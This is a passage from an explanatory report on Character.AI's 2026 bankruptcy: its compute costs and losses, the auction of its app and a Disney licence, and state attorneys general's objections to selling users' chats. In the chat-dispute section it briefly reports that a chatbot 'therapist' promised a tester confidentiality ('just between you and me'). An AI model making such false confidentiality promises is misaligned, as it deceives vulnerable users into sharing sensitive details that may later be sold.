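Halpern's warning and the company's reassurance were both predictions. To test them, researchers would need to know how many teenagers stayed for Stories and the Feed, how many moved to other chatbots, and how the most attached teenagers fared compared with similar teenagers who kept their access. Character.AI could get the first number from its own records, but it mentioned neither feature in its bankruptcy announcements of October and December 2026.

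The platform's total user count is a poor substitute. The company had about 20 million monthly users when it announced the ban. iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (2026) reports that it had 12 million users when it filed for bankruptcy a year later. If the two figures are comparable, the platform lost 8 million users, of whom fewer than 2 million could have been declared minors. Most of the loss would then be people who had given an adult age, possibly driven away by the advertisements and unpopular new models. But the figures may not be comparable. Bot Mutiny reports that the states' court notice of October 2026 still listed more than 20 million monthly users, perhaps from an older count.

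Teenagers could easily have moved to another chatbot. Before the ban took full effect, KQED reported that nearly three in four teenagers in Common Sense Media's polling had used an AI chatbot and about half used one regularly. Anand had already said that earlier restrictions sent teenagers to less safe services, though he gave no figures. A teenager who switched after the ban would have stopped chatting on Character.AI but would not necessarily have been safer.

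The reactions to the ban don't show whether it made teenagers better off. Teenagers' own accounts would help answer that, but neither KQED nor Bloomberg Government quotes any.

### Why the company ran out of money

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs, possible litigation liabilities and its dealings with regulators. Colin Adams, by then chief executive, described its finances in a court declaration. Koebler (2026) reported on the declaration for 404 Media in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, and Bot Mutiny gives the figures from that report.

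The computing power to run its AI models cost the company $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. From January to August 2026 it cost $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, and at times less than $1 million. Revenue from all sources, including advertising, peaked at $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement. Many employees had left because they doubted the company would survive.

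The company said that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. Its figures support this. Salaries and benefits cost about $2.5 million a month in 2026, bringing the combined cost of staff and compute to about $9.5 million a month. Even if the company had had no legal costs and had matched its highest monthly revenue every month, it would have lost about $4.2 million a month.

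The figures do not show how much the company lost because of the ban, since they do not separate minors from adults or compare the months just before the ban with the months just after it. Compute spending fell in 2026, but Adams attributed the company's savings to cheaper chips, staff cuts, and adapting openly available models instead of building its own.

It isn't clear that losing minors' chat made the monthly losses worse. Every conversation costs money, so a company that spends more on compute than it earns can reduce its losses by losing users. If minors had accounted for 10 percent of both compute and revenue in 2025, for example, losing them would have saved the company about $1 million a month on compute and cost it at most $530,000 a month in revenue. The real shares could be very different, and the ban may have hurt the company in other ways, such as by making investors doubt that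 it could grow. But the company had a serious problem well before the ban. In 2024, its monthly spending on compute alone was more than twice what it ever earned in a month.

Koebler argued that many AI companies have the same problem, but that the largest can keep going because they raise new money or cover the cost with advertising profits from other products. Character.AI raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, but by late 2026 it was looking for a buyer.

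### The auction

Character.AI chose Disney as the "stalking horse" for part of its assets in bankruptcy, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A stalking horse is a bidder whose offer sets a minimum price for the auction. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, a year after it had ordered Character.AI to stop using Disney characters. US bankruptcy law allows a company to sell its assets largely free of earlier claims if a judge approves.

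On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day earlier, as the opening bidder for the app itself, with a bid of $10 million in cash. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge accepted the opening bid only on condition that Character.AI name the backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

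On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform and that Disney had won its licence for the $20 million it had offered. The winning bid for the platform included $24.7 million in cash (The News International, *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business...*, 2026), and non-cash consideration brought the total to more than $32 million (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026). The court still has to approve the sale, so Faisal's statement that Character.AI "has a new owner" is premature.

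### The dispute over users' chats

The platform's sale includes users' conversations, and state attorneys general had been asking for limits on this since October. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the contract form offered to bidders left out all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia. Forty-two attorneys general filed a formal challenge on 23 November.

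The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) summarises the case against the sale. The chats cover subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and each one comes with the user's profile, IP address and any risk score the company had assigned. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. It could also pass the data to a new owner without telling users or the court.

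The states argued that bankruptcy did not free the company from privacy law or from its own promises. The company had told users in its policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Under federal law, a company needs a parent's verified consent before it passes on the personal details of a child under 13. The states asked the court to reject the sale terms, to reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, and to deny it a $350,000 fee if another bidder won. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

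Some of the states' concerns were about the bidder's anonymity, and these mattered much less once the company named Octave. The privacy objection is stronger, because many users wrote to Characters that posed as confidential advisers, and those who believed them had little reason to expect a sale. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a chatbot "therapist" promising a tester that anything shared would stay "just between you and me".

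Character.AI replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it was not selling user data to a data buyer. It said that Smirks and Pangs would run the platform, and that users' information would move with it so that users could keep their accounts, Characters and chat histories. The company also said that the accounts of users under 18, and any associated data, would not transfer.

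This is a reasonable explanation for moving adults' chats, since the app would be worth much less to them without their conversations. But it doesn't explain why the buyer should be free to ignore deletion requests or resell the data. The company said Smirks and Pangs was committed to high privacy standards, but that assurance is weaker protection than a condition in the court's order.

Excluding minors meets one of the states' main demands, though perhaps not fully. The states objected to the sale of any chats that users "created when they were minors". A user who was 16 in 2024 is now an adult, so the company's promise about under-18 accounts may not cover what that user wrote at 16. It also might not cover a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 and whom the age model missed. The company did not say whether it would delete the data it was excluding.

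Jones wanted the court to go further and pause the sale of both the data and the AI models until it knew how the company had built the models. The concern is that the company may have trained them on data it had no right to collect. Leaving children's chats out of the sale would not remove whatever the models had already learned from them.

But at the August rate of loss, a three-month pause would cost $24 million to $27 million, about as much as the whole cash bid. The company had warned in *An Update on Character.ai* that it would wind the platform down if it received no workable offer. It now has a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, in case the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through.

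The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December.

### What the sale means for Stories and minors

The company's statement of 2 December does not mention Stories or the Feed. Smirks and Pangs is buying the website, the apps and the AI models, so it could presumably keep both features running for adults, who have always been able to use them.

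For minors, the sale could end the service that the company designed after the ban. If their accounts do not transfer, they will lose their profiles and whatever they made. The company has not said whether the new owner will let minors open new accounts, or whether those accounts would include Stories. A buyer that wanted to avoid further trouble with the states might well admit only adults, which would require age checks at registration as well as for chat.

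It may also need new people to run them. Disney has said it will hire most of Character.AI's workforce, according to Harrison Dupré, while the November contract required Smirks and Pangs to hire only the company's top lawyer.
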